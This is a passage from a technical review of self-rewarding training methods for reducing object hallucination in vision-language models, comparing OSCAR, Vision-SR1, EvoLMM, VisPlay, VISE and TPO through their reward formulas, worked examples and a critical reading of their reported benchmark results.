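| yes | yes | yes | 32.0 | 9.7 |

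Without COCO's annotations, the model's verdicts on its own sentences lowered CHAIRs by only 3.4 points, even with the tree search. Once the gated reward was in place, adding the verdicts lowered CHAIRs by another 12 points, so they helped much more as part of the full system than alone.

A plausible reason is that each reward covers a weakness of the other. About half of LLaVA's captions contain a hallucinated object, and the gate gives all of those the same reward of zero, whether they contain one false object or five. The sentence reward can still rank them. It cannot catch an error that the model approves, but the gate can, if the object belongs to a COCO category. (The gated reward also includes the model's quality score, so the table does not isolate the effect of the annotations.)

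The evidence for the tree search is thin. Chen and colleagues credit it with the drop from 46.7 to 32.0, but they also added the gated reward between those two results. In the only comparison that changes just the search, the figure is 46.7 without tree search and 45.6 with it, a difference that could be chance. They also trained a comparison model with beam search and what they describe as the same hallucination reward. It reached 38.4, well below the 45.6 from the sentence reward with tree search. The comparison model may have trained for more rounds or used the gate, but this is unclear from the description.

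DPO may not be essential either. Plain fine-tuning on 10,000 captions selected by OSCAR brought AMBER's CHAIR to 4.5 and Hal to 15.4, about as good as three rounds of DPO. Fine-tuning on LLaVA's unselected captions had almost no effect, so the improvement came from the selection, which relied partly on COCO's annotations.

The sentence verdicts alone have a surprisingly small effect, given how well questions about single objects work. When Wang and Lai used only the model's yes/no answers to block objects during writing, LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIRs fell from 50.0 to 30.6 without training. Object recall fell from 80.1 to 76.4, and writing took 14% longer. OSCAR needed two rounds of training and COCO's annotations to get CHAIRs below 30.6.

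One method acts on the verdicts directly and the other trains on them, but the wording of the question is probably part of the explanation. RLAIF-V's judge also did far better with single claims than with whole answers, and a sentence with three objects is somewhere between the two. A version of OSCAR that asked about each object separately, without the gate, would show how useful the model's own verdicts can be.

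## Vision-SR1: rewarding descriptions that can replace the image

OSCAR has the model judge whether its sentences are true. In *Vision-SR1*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead reward a description when the model can answer a question about the image from the description alone, since the description then probably contains what the question needs. They released the method in August 2025, and it appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

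Vision-SR1 is reinforcement learning with GRPO and uses no preference pairs. Every training question comes with a known correct answer, which decides both rewards. The model supplies only the test of the description, so "self-rewarding" means less here than it did for CSR, which had no answer key. (Systems with no correct answer at all need a different kind of reward.)

Vision-SR1 rewards the description separately because a correct final answer is weak evidence of a correct description. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, using puzzles where a script can check perception and reasoning separately. Correct final answers correlated at 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning, but only at 0.34 to 0.43 with correct perception. Rewarding answers alone therefore mostly trains reasoning.

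### Two passes on one question

1. In the first pass, the model receives the image and the question. It writes a description that should be enough to answer the question, then its reasoning, then a short answer.
2. In the second pass, the same model receives the question and the description, but not the image. It reasons and answers again.

With $a$ as the first answer, $\hat a$ as the second and $a^*$ as the correct one, the two rewards are

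$$r_{\text{ans}} = \mathbb{1}[a = a^*], \qquad r_{\text{vis}} = \mathbb{1}[\hat a = a^*]$$

Each reward also includes a small bonus for following the output format, which the example below ignores.

Take the picture of the dog, the frisbee, the person and the car, with the question "What is the dog trying to catch?" Four responses might go like this:

| | Description | Answer with the image | Answer from the description | $r_{\text{ans}}$ | $r_{\text{vis}}$ |
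|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "A dog leaps for a frisbee while a person watches." | frisbee | frisbee | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | "A dog plays in a park near a person." | frisbee | ball | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | "A dog leaps for a frisbee beside a bench." | frisbee | frisbee | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | "A dog jumps for a ball." | ball | ball | 0 | 0 |

Response 2 has the right answer but leaves the frisbee out of the description, so the second pass fails. Response 3 describes a bench that isn't in the image and still gets both rewards.

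### Separate advantages for the two rewards

Vision-SR1 computes GRPO's group-relative training signal, called the advantage, separately for the two rewards:

$$A_{\text{ans}} = \frac{r_{\text{ans}} - \mu_{\text{ans}}}{\sigma_{\text{ans}}}, \qquad A_{\text{vis}} = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - \mu_{\text{vis}}}{\sigma_{\text{vis}}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and the standard deviation of that reward. In the example, the answer rewards average 0.75, so responses 1 to 3 get an advantage of +0.58 and response 4 gets −1.73. The description rewards average 0.5, which gives +1 to responses 1 and 3 and −1 to responses 2 and 4.

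Adding the rewards first would give Response 2 a total of 1, against an average of 1.25, and therefore a single advantage of −0.30. Training would then make both its correct answer and its poor description less likely. With separate advantages, the answer gets +0.58 and the description test gets −1.

The two advantages enter the policy loss as a sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{actor}} = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i,t}\Big(A^{(i)}_{\text{ans}}\log\pi_\theta(a^{(i)}_{\text{ans},t}) + A^{(i)}_{\text{vis}}\log\pi_\theta(a^{(i)}_{\text{vis},t})\Big)$$

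Here $B$ is the number of sampled responses, and $a_{\text{ans},t}$ and $a_{\text{vis},t}$ are the tokens weighted by their respective advantages. Each part also has its own penalty for moving away from the earlier model.

In this formula, Li and colleagues define $a_{\text{vis},t}$ as the tokens of the second pass, but the model writes the description in the first pass, and the description is only part of the prompt in the second. Taken literally, the reward for a good description would train the model to answer questions from text, and only the answer reward would train it to write descriptions. This does not match the stated aim, and the code may assign the advantages differently.

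The second pass adds fairly little training time because it needs no other model. Twenty training steps on the 7B model took about 13 hours, compared with 10.5 hours for ordinary GRPO.

### Small gains, and several possible causes

The training set has about 47,000 questions from 24 public datasets on mathematics, science and general visual understanding. Li and colleagues trained three models on it for 200 steps and compared them with models trained on the same data using only the answer reward.

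| Base model | Average of 7 benchmarks, answer reward only | Average, Vision-SR1 | HallusionBench, answer reward only | HallusionBench, Vision-SR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.1 | 48.8 | 67.4 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.7 | 52.2 | 66.6 | 68.9 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 46.0 | 49.5 | 74.3 | 75.6 |

All three models improved slightly on both measures. HallusionBench consists of yes/no questions, many of them about charts, maps and optical illusions. It tests whether a model relies on prior knowledge when the image contradicts it. Neither HallusionBench nor the other benchmarks measure whether captions mention objects that aren't in the image, so these results can't be compared with the CHAIR reductions from CSR or OSCAR.

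The comparison models in the table also used a different output format. A stricter control used the same format as Vision-SR1 (description, reasoning, answer) but dropped the description reward, so the format doesn't explain gains over it. Adding the reward raised the average from 47.6 to 48.8 for the 3B model and from 50.3 to 52.2 for the 7B model. It also raised the HallusionBench score from 65.8 to 68.3 for the 3B model and from 67.8 to 68.9 for the 7B model.

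But at 7B, about three fifths of the average gain came from one benchmark, VisNumBench, which tests number sense. The model's score there rose from 35.7 to 43.5, while its scores on the other six benchmarks rose by an average of 0.8 points. The paper also contains a second version of this ablation, which gives rather different scores for models with the same names. The 7B model's score on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions from many academic subjects, is 49.1 in one version and 40.7 in the other. The average gains are similar in both versions (1.4 and 1.1 points in the second), but a one-point difference on any single benchmark means little.

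It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better perception. The second pass gives the model practice in reasoning from text, and its text-only scores improved. On MATH-500, a set of written math problems, the 7B model scored 70.8 with Vision-SR1 and 68.2 with the answer reward alone. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the scores were 56.1 and 53.4. A model that reasons better from text will also do better on many questions about images. The control can't separate this effect from better perception, because it removed the description reward and the separate advantages together.

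*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) gives more reason for caution. It describes "blind gains", which are improvements a model makes during reinforcement learning without visual information. It also found that long training on real images can weaken a model's ability to locate and read visual details while its benchmark gains persist.

Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) re-tested the released Vision-SR1 models on eight reasoning benchmarks in *Seeing with You*. The 7B model averaged 44.9, compared with 42.5 for the untrained model and 45.5 for a model they trained with ordinary GRPO on a different dataset. At 3B, Vision-SR1 averaged 38.8 and ordinary GRPO averaged 38.0. Because the training data differed, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward, but any advantage over ordinary GRPO appears small.

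### The language shortcut rate

Li and colleagues also tried to measure how often a model answers correctly without an adequate description. They call this the language shortcut rate:

$$\text{LSR} = \frac{\text{responses with a correct answer and an insufficient description}}{\text{all responses}}$$

Vision-SR1 tested each description by giving it to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the question but without the image. If Gemini couldn't answer correctly, the description counted as insufficient. Response 2 in the example would count as a language shortcut.

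The name is too strong, though, because in the first pass the model still has the image while it reasons and answers. It may have used the frisbee's visual tokens without mentioning the frisbee in its description. A high rate shows that descriptions are incomplete, but not that the model guessed from language. Gemini can also fail to solve a problem from a good description, which may be one reason the rates were high in mathematics.

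The reported average fell from 10.4% to 9.4% for the 3B model and from 10.1% to 9.8% for the 7B model, though the 3B model's rate on HallusionBench rose from 8.5% to 10.1%. Even these small drops in the average are doubtful, because the reported averages don't match the seven benchmark rates they are supposed to summarize. Those rates average 9.1% before and 8.4% after for the 3B model, and 8.7% both times for the 7B model. In another version of the comparison, which used eight benchmarks, the 7B model's rate fell from 15.5% to 4.7% on MathVerse, a benchmark of mathematics with diagrams, but rose on four of the other seven. These results are little evidence that the description reward made the descriptions more complete.

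### False descriptions that pass

The reward depends on whether a description leads to the right answer, so a false description can earn it. Suppose the question about the dog picture is "Is there an animal in the image?" The description "A cat sleeps on a sofa" is wrong in every detail, but it leads to the correct answer, yes, so it earns the full reward.

A description can also contain the answer outright. Suppose a question asks which utensil lies beside a plate of broccoli. The model can guess "fork" from its language prior and write "There is a fork beside the plate." The second pass only has to copy the word. If the guess is right, the description earns its reward whether or not the model used the image. This answer leakage gets the same reward as accurate perception, because a description based on the image would also contain the word "fork."

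Some descriptions pass by luck. The training data includes FigureQA, a set of yes/no questions about charts, and a model should get about half of them right by guessing.

The reward does not penalize invented details that are irrelevant to the question, such as the bench in response 3. This matters most for object hallucination, because a description usually names many objects and the question concerns only one or two. The model can lose the reward by leaving out a relevant object, but rarely by adding a false one. RLAIF-V's count of rejected claims has the opposite bias. Vision-SR1 probably encourages longer descriptions that name more objects, both real and invented, but nobody seems to have measured its captions with CHAIR or AMBER.

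The language shortcut rate misses the same problems as the reward. Gemini would also answer yes from the description of the cat, so that response wouldn't count as a shortcut.

### How well the reward tracks perception

Wu and colleagues tested the reward on two tasks in which each image has exactly one correct description. In one, the model must list the edges of a drawn graph and color its nodes so that no two neighbors share a color. In the other, it must copy out a partly filled Sudoku grid and solve it. They compared several possible rewards with the correctness of the description, using 2B models from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families. They then trained the Qwen model on the graph task with some of these rewards.

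| Reward | Correlation with a correct description | Correct descriptions after training |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.35–0.42 | 22.6% |
| CLIP similarity | about 0–0.08 | not tested |
| Vision-SR1's test, one try | 0.32–0.47 | 21.8% |
| Vision-SR1's test, average of four tries | 0.66–0.71 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash as teacher | 0.72–0.96 | 25.0% |
| Known correct description | 1 | 25.4% |

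(In training, every reward except the first was mixed equally with the final-answer reward.)

With one try, as in Vision-SR1, the test tracked perception about as well as the final answer did, and adding it to the training reward didn't help. The drop from 22.6% to 21.8% isn't evidence of harm, because it amounts to only 4 of 500 test puzzles. The CLIP score was nearly useless here, as expected, since it captures fine detail poorly.

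Averaging four tries helped a lot, probably because a small model often fails to solve a hard puzzle even from a correct description. Averaging more tries wouldn't help with leakage, because a description that contains the answer will pass nearly every time.

These tasks are much stricter than describing a photograph because one wrong digit makes the whole description count as false. Wu and colleagues also added the rewards together, so their result doesn't test Vision-SR1's use of separate advantages. Still, this is the most direct check of the reward so far, and it gives no sign that the reward improves perception on a single try.

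### Attempts to close the leak

Miao and colleagues identified answer leakage, where the description gives away the final answer, as a key failure in their system PRCO, which uses a similar reward. In PRCO, one model acts as both an observer, which writes a description for the question, and a solver, which answers from that description. The observer's reward is the fraction of eight solver attempts that are correct. Another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, reads the question and the description and sets the reward to zero if it detects leakage.

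Without this leakage check, the 7B model's average over eight benchmarks fell from 49.6 to 48.7. Most of the drop came from the mathematics benchmark WeMath, which fell from 50.3 to 44.2. Two of the other scores were higher without the check. Leakage may therefore substantially lower scores on some tasks, but the overall effect was small.

The check removes only one kind of false pass. It never receives the image, so it can't reject the description of the cat on the sofa. When GPT-5.5 rated four descriptions for each of 200 training questions, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with PRCO's rewards. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the reward doesn't verify every visual statement. They also give the solver the image again after the first 40 training steps, which improves its answers but lets some incomplete descriptions pass.

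*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) instead uses a separate, strong text-only model for the second pass, answering from the description. Fewer good descriptions then fail because of weak reasoning, but a description that leaks the answer would still pass.

*CapRL* (2025) tests descriptions more broadly, rewarding a caption according to how well a separate text-only model can answer multiple-choice questions from it, after filtering out questions that don't require the image. *CapRL++* (2026) extends this to video. With more questions, a caption can't earn a high reward just by containing one answer, and an invented object is more likely to cause a mistake. But an invented object still goes unpenalized if no question involves it. According to *CCCaption* (2026), reinforcement learning for captions has led to overly long descriptions and severe hallucinations. *CCCaption* rewards correctness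 as well as completeness to address this.

The remaining option is a judge with access to the image. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B on the Vision-SR1 data and had a 30B model from the same family check whether each description was accurate and sufficient for the question. Compared with the answer reward alone, this raised the score from 27.4 to 28.7 on MathVerse and from 24.2 to 25.1 on MMMU-Pro, but left it at 63.6 on HallusionBench. Such a judge could reject the cat on the sofa, but the model would no longer be testing its own descriptions.

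## EvoLMM and VISE: from rewarding agreement to testing dependence on the image

Vision-SR1 needs a known correct answer for every training question. In November 2025, two systems dropped that requirement and trained on images without questions, answers or captions. *EvoLMM* (Thawakar, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) and *VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) use one copy of a model to ask questions about an image and another copy to answer each question several times. Both systems reward answers that agree with each other. VISE, a 2026 system from much of the EvoLMM team, also uses unlabeled images, but it rewards the model for responding correctly when the image changes.

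### Agreement in place of an answer key

Both roles in EvoLMM start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and each trains its own LoRA matrices.

1. The proposer writes a question about an image.
2. The solver answers it five times.
3. Each answer earns a reward that grows with the share of the five answers that match it.
4. The proposer earns a reward if the solver was moderately uncertain.

The solver's reward for answer $y_i$ is

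$$r_i = p(y_i)^{\gamma}\,\Big(1 - \lambda\max\{0,\,(w_i-\tau)/\tau\}\Big)$$

where $p(y_i)$ is the share of answers that match $y_i$, and $\gamma = 0.7$ softens the differences between shares. The second factor is a small penalty for wordiness: $w_i$ counts the words before the final answer, $\tau$ is a target of six words, and $\lambda$ is 0.1.

The proposer's reward depends on the entropy of the answers, $H = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, which is 0 when all five agree and about 1.61 when all five differ:

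$$r_{\text{prop}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(H-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \mu = 0.9,\ \sigma = 0.35$$

Leaving out the wordiness penalty, the formulas give these rewards:

| How the five answers split | $H$ | Reward for the most common answer | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 4–1 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 1.61 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

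By design, the proposer has to keep finding harder questions as the solver improves. But its best questions are those on which only three of five answers agree, and the majority answer to those questions is less likely to be right.

VisPlay has the same problem. Its questioner receives a reward of $1 - |2c - 1|$, where $c$ is the share of the most common answer, so the reward peaks when half of the answers agree. The answering model trains with GRPO on questions with $c$ between 0.25 and 0.75. Its reward is 1 if an answer matches the majority and 0 otherwise. He et al. used another language model to estimate how often the majority was right. The estimate fell from 72% in the first round to 65% in the second and 61% in the third, as the questions got harder.

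### Gains on charts and mathematics

Thawakar and colleagues trained EvoLMM for 6,000 steps on about 6,000 images of charts, diagrams and geometric figures. Its score rose from 84.0 to 86.7 on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, and from 68.5 to 70.5 on MathVista, which tests mathematics with images. Scores on six other reasoning benchmarks rose by 0.6 to 1.2 points. A version with an all-or-nothing majority reward raised three of the eight scores by at most 0.6 points and lowered the other five, with the largest drop on MathVerse, from 43.8 to 42.1. The team attributes this to early answers, which vary so much that a majority reward gives the solver almost nothing to learn from.

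They report similar gains for three other model families, but those results deserve little weight. The gains for InternVL3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.2-11B are identical to the hundredth of a point on four benchmarks: 2.00 on MathVista, 1.08 on MathVision, 1.30 on MathVerse and 0.99 on MMMU. Separate training runs on different models would almost never match this closely.

VisPlay's gains look much larger. Over three rounds, the average for Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from 30.6 to 47.3, and nearly half of that gain came from HallusionBench, where its score rose from 32.8 to 90.5. A score of 32.8 is well below chance on yes/no questions, so the untrained model was probably answering in the wrong format. MiMo-VL-7B's HallusionBench score fell from 87.2 to 74.6. Either change is hard to attribute to a difference in visual perception.

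### Agreement from the language prior

The answer a solver gives most often can be wrong. Suppose the proposer is given Rohrbach and colleagues' image of a plate of broccoli without a fork and asks, "Which utensil is beside the plate?" The solver answers "fork" three times, "spoon" once and "none", the correct answer, once.

Each "fork" earns 0.70, and the other two answers earn 0.32. EvoLMM makes an answer more likely when its reward exceeds a running average and less likely when it doesn't. If that average is near 0.55, the mean of these five rewards, "fork" becomes more likely and "none" becomes less likely. The proposer earns 0.99 for a question that already assumes a utensil. Once the solver answers "fork" every time, it earns the full reward. It could do this without using the image, because any answer that depends only on the wording of the question gets perfect agreement.

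Agreement is still a useful signal if the majority is usually right. In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026) had people check the labels for 500 self-generated questions. Of the majority labels that passed a confidence filter, 24% were wrong, compared with 18% of the labels a model judge picked from the same five answers. In one example, three of five answers count two mugs where there is one. That error may come from perception rather than the language prior, but the reward is the same in either case.

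Their own system, VQS, avoids voting. The model turns an image into a structured record, such as a list of objects with their positions. Fixed programs then write questions from the record and compute the answers. Finally, the model checks each fact behind an answer with a separate yes/no question, much as RLAIF-V's judge checks single claims. This reduced wrong answers to about 6% but discarded 24% of the questions.

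*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) ranks training signals from strongest to weakest, starting with formal verifiers and ending with a model's unaided assessment of itself. Agreement is close to the bottom. The paper also lists self-confirming loops as a typical failure. Among later systems of this kind, *Ask, Solve, Generate* (2026) extends the approach to models that also create images, and its conclusion acknowledges that the solver's quality limits the supervision. *RISE* (2026) tries to make the loop more reliable by controlling the quality and variety of the questions.

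### Agreement-trained models on captions and POPE

Venkatraman, Thawkar and colleagues (2026), in *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models*, tested whether agreement training helps a model describe images. They compared VisPlay, EvoLMM and others on the same base models from the Qwen3-VL family. Part of the comparison uses CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption's wording matches several human-written captions, with extra weight on rarer phrases. These are the results at 2B:

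| Model | POPE accuracy | CHAIRi | Object recall | CIDEr, COCO | CIDEr, NoCaps | CIDEr, TextCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 89.01 | 13.21 | 72.09 | 21.54 | 19.52 | 22.20 |
| + VisPlay | 89.32 | 13.22 | 71.32 | 23.85 | 19.14 | 22.11 |
| + EvoLMM | 87.59 | 12.99 | 70.99 | 20.84 | 18.75 | 23.04 |

Neither method reliably improved captions. EvoLMM hallucinated slightly less but named fewer of the objects present. Its POPE accuracy fell by 1.42 points, which Venkatraman and colleagues cite as a sign of inconsistent grounding.

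That drop is doubtful. EvoLMM's F1 score on the same questions rose from 88.37 to 88.51. Half of POPE's questions concern objects that are present, so accuracy can be calculated from the published precision and recall, and it comes to 88.9% both before and after training. Either some of EvoLMM's answers were neither yes nor no, or one of the numbers is wrong. EvoLMM's POPE accuracy rose by about 0.2 points at 8B and 32B, and Thawakar and colleagues measured a rise from 87.6 to 88.4 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. There is therefore little evidence that agreement training makes a model worse at recognizing objects, and better evidence that it doesn't help much.

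The training images may explain some of this. EvoLMM learned from charts and diagrams, while the captions mostly describe everyday photographs. Vision-Zero, another system in the comparison, trains a model through a game about images. The version trained on real-world photographs raised the 2B model's CIDEr score on COCO by 4.0 points, while the chart version left it unchanged. Venkatraman and colleagues argue that the mismatch isn't the full explanation, because an agreement reward never requires the model to describe the image.

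### VISE's two rewards

VISE (Visual Invariance Self-Evolution) rewards the model for reacting correctly to changes in the image. It needs only the model being trained, whereas CSR needed CLIP to make its reward depend on the image.

1. The model writes a short query for a prominent object in the image, such as "the brown dog".
2. It predicts a box around that object.
3. VISE flips, crops, or slightly rotates, scales and shifts the image, and the model predicts a box for the same query again.
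4. VISE blurs the area inside the first box. The model then answers whether the object is clearly visible, once for the original image and once for the blurred one.

The geometric reward compares the second box, $B_{\text{new}}$, with the place where the first box should have landed after the change, $B_{\text{proj}}$:

$$R_{\text{geo}} = \frac{\text{GIoU}(B_{\text{proj}}, B_{\text{new}}) + 1}{2}, \qquad \text{GIoU} = \frac{|B_{\text{proj}}\cap B_{\text{new}}|}{|B_{\text{proj}}\cup B_{\text{new}}|} - \frac{|C| - |B_{\text{proj}}\cup B_{\text{new}}|}{|C|}$$

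The first fraction is the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. $C$ is the smallest box that encloses both, so the second fraction grows as the boxes move apart.

The semantic reward uses the two visibility answers, $v$ for the original image and $\tilde v$ for the blurred one, where 1 means visible:

$$R_{\text{sem}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v = 1 \text{ and } \tilde v = 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

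The total reward is the average of the two.

Suppose the dog in the running example occupies a box from 100 to 400 horizontally and from 400 to 800 vertically, in an image that measures 1,000 units each way. After a horizontal flip, the box should run from 600 to 900 horizontally. If the model predicts 620 to 920 with the correct vertical coordinates, the GIoU is 0.875 and $R_{\text{geo}}$ is 0.94. If it repeats the old box, the GIoU is −0.25 and $R_{\text{geo}}$ is 0.38. If both visibility answers are correct, the total is 0.97 for the first prediction and 0.69 for the second.

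Venkatraman and colleagues trained on 4,000 COCO images without captions, boxes or labels. They froze the vision encoder, reasoning that it already represents images well but that the language model uses its output poorly. Training the 2B model took 16 hours on eight GPUs.

VISE uses its reward to train the model only on the text that contains the predicted box, never on captions. Any improvement in captions therefore has to carry over from locating objects.

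### Bears that the model sees as wolves

These tests should catch an object that comes purely from the language prior. If the model asks for a fork that isn't in the picture, it has nothing to locate, so its boxes probably won't move together when the image is flipped. If it reports a fork because forks often appear with plates, blurring an arbitrary spot won't change its answer, and $R_{\text{sem}}$ is 0.

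The tests fail to catch an object that the model sees but misnames. One photograph in the paper shows three black bears on a forest path. EvoLMM described them as resembling wolves, while the VISE-trained model correctly called them bears. But if a model under VISE training consistently mistook the bears for wolves, it would write the query "the largest wolf" and draw a box around the largest bear. When the image was flipped, the box would move with the animal, and when the animal was blurred, the model would answer that no wolf is visible. It would earn the same reward as a model that called the animal a bear, because both rewards measure whether the output depends on the image, not whether the name is right. A low wall that the encoder represents as a bench would pass in the same way.

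The visibility question also has a loophole, because the prompt tells the model to answer no if the object is "too blurred/obscured". The model can pass by detecting the blur, without checking whether the object is still visible.

Another weakness is that neither formula penalizes a box for being too large. Blurring a box around the whole image hides the object, and flipping the image leaves the box in the same place, so such a box would earn close to the full reward. But VISE limits how far the model can drift from its original state, which probably prevents this extreme. Imprecise boxes also matter less for captions than wrong names do.

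The choice of objects matters more, because the prompt asks for one prominent, unambiguous object per image. Models tend to hallucinate late in a caption, after describing the obvious things, so VISE trains mostly on objects that the model is least likely to get wrong.

### Large gains at 2B and small ones elsewhere

Each cell gives the score before and after VISE training.

| Model | CHAIRi | CHAIRs | Object recall | POPE accuracy |
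|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 13.21 → 8.21 | 45.96 → 40.51 | 72.09 → 72.31 | 89.01 → 90.03 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 12.91 → 11.90 | 44.58 → 43.02 | 74.86 → 75.74 | 89.73 → 89.86 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.20 → 10.84 | 43.42 → 41.53 | 75.42 → 75.84 | 89.91 → 90.32 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 10.85 → 10.42 | 42.63 → 41.87 | 76.53 → 77.46 | 90.35 → 90.81 |

Recall rose slightly at every size with VISE, unlike with OSCAR and CSR. Naming fewer of the objects present therefore does not explain VISE's lower hallucination rates.

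But the 5.0-point drop in CHAIRi occurred only in the smallest model, at 2B. The drop was 1.0 point at 4B and about 0.4 at 8B and 32B. Three models from other families, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, improved by about 0.3 points each. Venkatraman and colleagues think that larger models already use the image well and so have less to gain. This can't be the full explanation, because the untrained 4B model hallucinated nearly as much as the untrained 2B model but improved only a fifth as much.

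The POPE gains are also small. Across three random seeds, the 8B model's accuracy was 89.91 ± 0.58 before training and 90.32 ± 0.45 after, a difference within the spread between runs.

The 2B result is also odd because CHAIRi fell by 38%, while the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell by only 12%. CHAIRi divides hallucinated object mentions by all object mentions, so naming real objects more often lowers the score. This repetition could account for part of the drop. Caption lengths would help settle this, but neither the paper nor its supplement lists them.

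Most of the improvement in the 2B model came from the blur test. Used alone, the blur test lowered CHAIRi by 4.15 points, compared with 1.35 for the box test. A control run with random rewards did not change CIDEr, so the gains in captioning depend on the rewards and not just on further training.

Heakl and colleagues found smaller effects on general ability. Over ten benchmarks, VISE raised the average score by 1.0 point at 2B, 1.0 at 4B and 0.7 at 8B, while VQS raised it by 3.2, 2.3 and 2.4. VISE lowered scores at all three sizes on LogicVista and MMStar, two tests of reasoning about images. Its developers had reported gains without tradeoffs, but their evaluation had not included either benchmark.

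### What a higher CIDEr score measures

VISE's most striking result is the CIDEr score on COCO, which rose from 21.5 to 38.4 for the 2B model. Better perception is unlikely to be the main cause. The untrained 32B model scores only 33.5, although it names more of the objects present than the trained 2B model and does slightly better on POPE. (Its two CHAIR rates are worse.)

COCO's human-written captions are single sentences of about ten words, while chat models tend to write more than a sentence. CIDEr gives correct captions lower scores when their style or length differs from the human captions. METEOR, which accepts synonyms and puts more weight on covering the content of the human captions, rose only from 26.3 to 27.4 for the 2B model. It should have risen further if the model had started to describe much more of the image correctly. A shift toward the short, plain wording of the human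 captions would raise CIDEr much more than METEOR. VISE could plausibly cause this shift as a side effect because it rewards short answers with box coordinates. Random rewards would not cause it because they favor no answer over another.

VISE's published example captions are long and detailed, which counts somewhat against this explanation, though the prompts may differ from those in the benchmark. There is also some evidence that the content improved, as the 2B model's score rose from 77.0 to 79.2 on CaptionQA, which tests how well a caption can stand in for its image. That gain is much more in line with the small rise in recall than with the near-doubling of CIDEr.

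### Token Preference Optimization

An earlier method applied the altered-image test to single words. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation*, add noise to the image and measure how much each token of an answer depends on the clean version:

$$s_i = \ell(y_i \mid x, v, y_{<i}) - \ell(y_i \mid x, v_c, y_{<i})$$

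Here $v$ is the clean image, $v_c$ is the noisy one, and $\ell$ is the logit, the model's raw score for a token before it becomes a probability. Words such as "frisbee" should have a high $s_i$, and words such as "the" a low one. The method, called TPO, turns this difference into a token reward:

$$c_i = \begin{cases} 0.5 + \sigma(s_i) & \text{in the better answer}\\ 1.5 - \sigma(s_i) & \text{in the worse answer}\end{cases}$$

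TPO multiplies each token's probability in the DPO loss by its $c_i$. Because the loss compares log-probabilities under the model and its reference, this adds $\log(c_i^{\theta}/c_i^{\text{ref}})$ to each token's log-ratio. Suppose $s_i$ for "frisbee" is 1 under the reference and training raises it to 3. In the better answer, $c_i$ rises from 1.23 to 1.45, which adds 0.17 to the log-ratio. In the worse answer, $c_i$ falls from 0.77 to 0.55, which subtracts 0.34. Both changes lower the loss, so TPO trains the model to depend more on the image in both answers.

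TPO takes its preference pairs from a version of RLHF-V's hand-corrected dataset with about 5,000 pairs, so human corrections, rather than the noise, determine which answer is better. It ignores the annotators' markings of which words they changed. Although its signal comes from the model itself, TPO is not a self-rewarding method because humans judge the answers. The human corrections also protect it from the problem with the bears. The word "wolf" may depend heavily on the image, but a human correction to "bear" still puts "wolf" in the worse answer.

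The fair comparison is with ordinary DPO on the same pairs. For LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Measure | Before | DPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER yes/no accuracy | 71.7 | 77.5 | 79.3 |
| Answers with a hallucination, MMHal-Bench | 61.5 | 58.3 | 51.0 |
| HallusionBench, original images | 42.6 | 37.4 | 41.8 |
| HallusionBench, edited images | 41.2 | 37.2 | 48.4 |

The last row is the best evidence for the image test, because people edited those images to make the answer from prior knowledge wrong, and TPO scored 11 points higher on them than DPO. When Gu and colleagues reversed the token rewards, accuracy on AMBER fell to 75.3%, below ordinary DPO, and hallucination on MMHal-Bench rose to 64.6%, worse than before training. The amount of noise hardly mattered above a low level, and even replacing the noisy image with a blank white one gave 78.0% on AMBER. On the stronger Qwen2-VL-7B, TPO left AMBER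 accuracy unchanged but reduced hallucination on MMHal-Bench from 29.0% to 18.8%. The extra pass with the noisy image made training about 40% longer. Most of these tests use questions. For object hallucination in descriptions, Gu and colleagues report a lower CHAIR on AMBER but do not report coverage.

The TPO paper also presents the token scores as evidence that the model looks more closely at the image. In correct reference answers, the average $s_i$ of nouns and adjectives rose from 1.83 to 5.72. But the average for all other words rose slightly more, from 0.90 to 4.87, although the image does little to help predict words like "the". This may be because TPO uses raw logits. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the model's probabilities, so a model can raise $s_i$ for every word by raising all its logits whenever the image is clean. Some of the measured increase may therefore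 have no effect on what the model writes.

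## How often the model approves its own perceptual errors

When a model judges its own captions, training can only target the errors it catches. Wang and Lai gave models only the image and asked about each object separately. The share of hallucinated objects that the models then classified as absent varied by model and dataset. A hallucinated object that the model still classifies as present is a confident hallucination.

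| Model and images | Hallucinations denied | Hallucinations approved | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO | 62% | 38% | 0.90 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, AMBER | 58% | 42% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, COCO | 62% | 38% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, AMBER | 44% | 56% | 0.95 |

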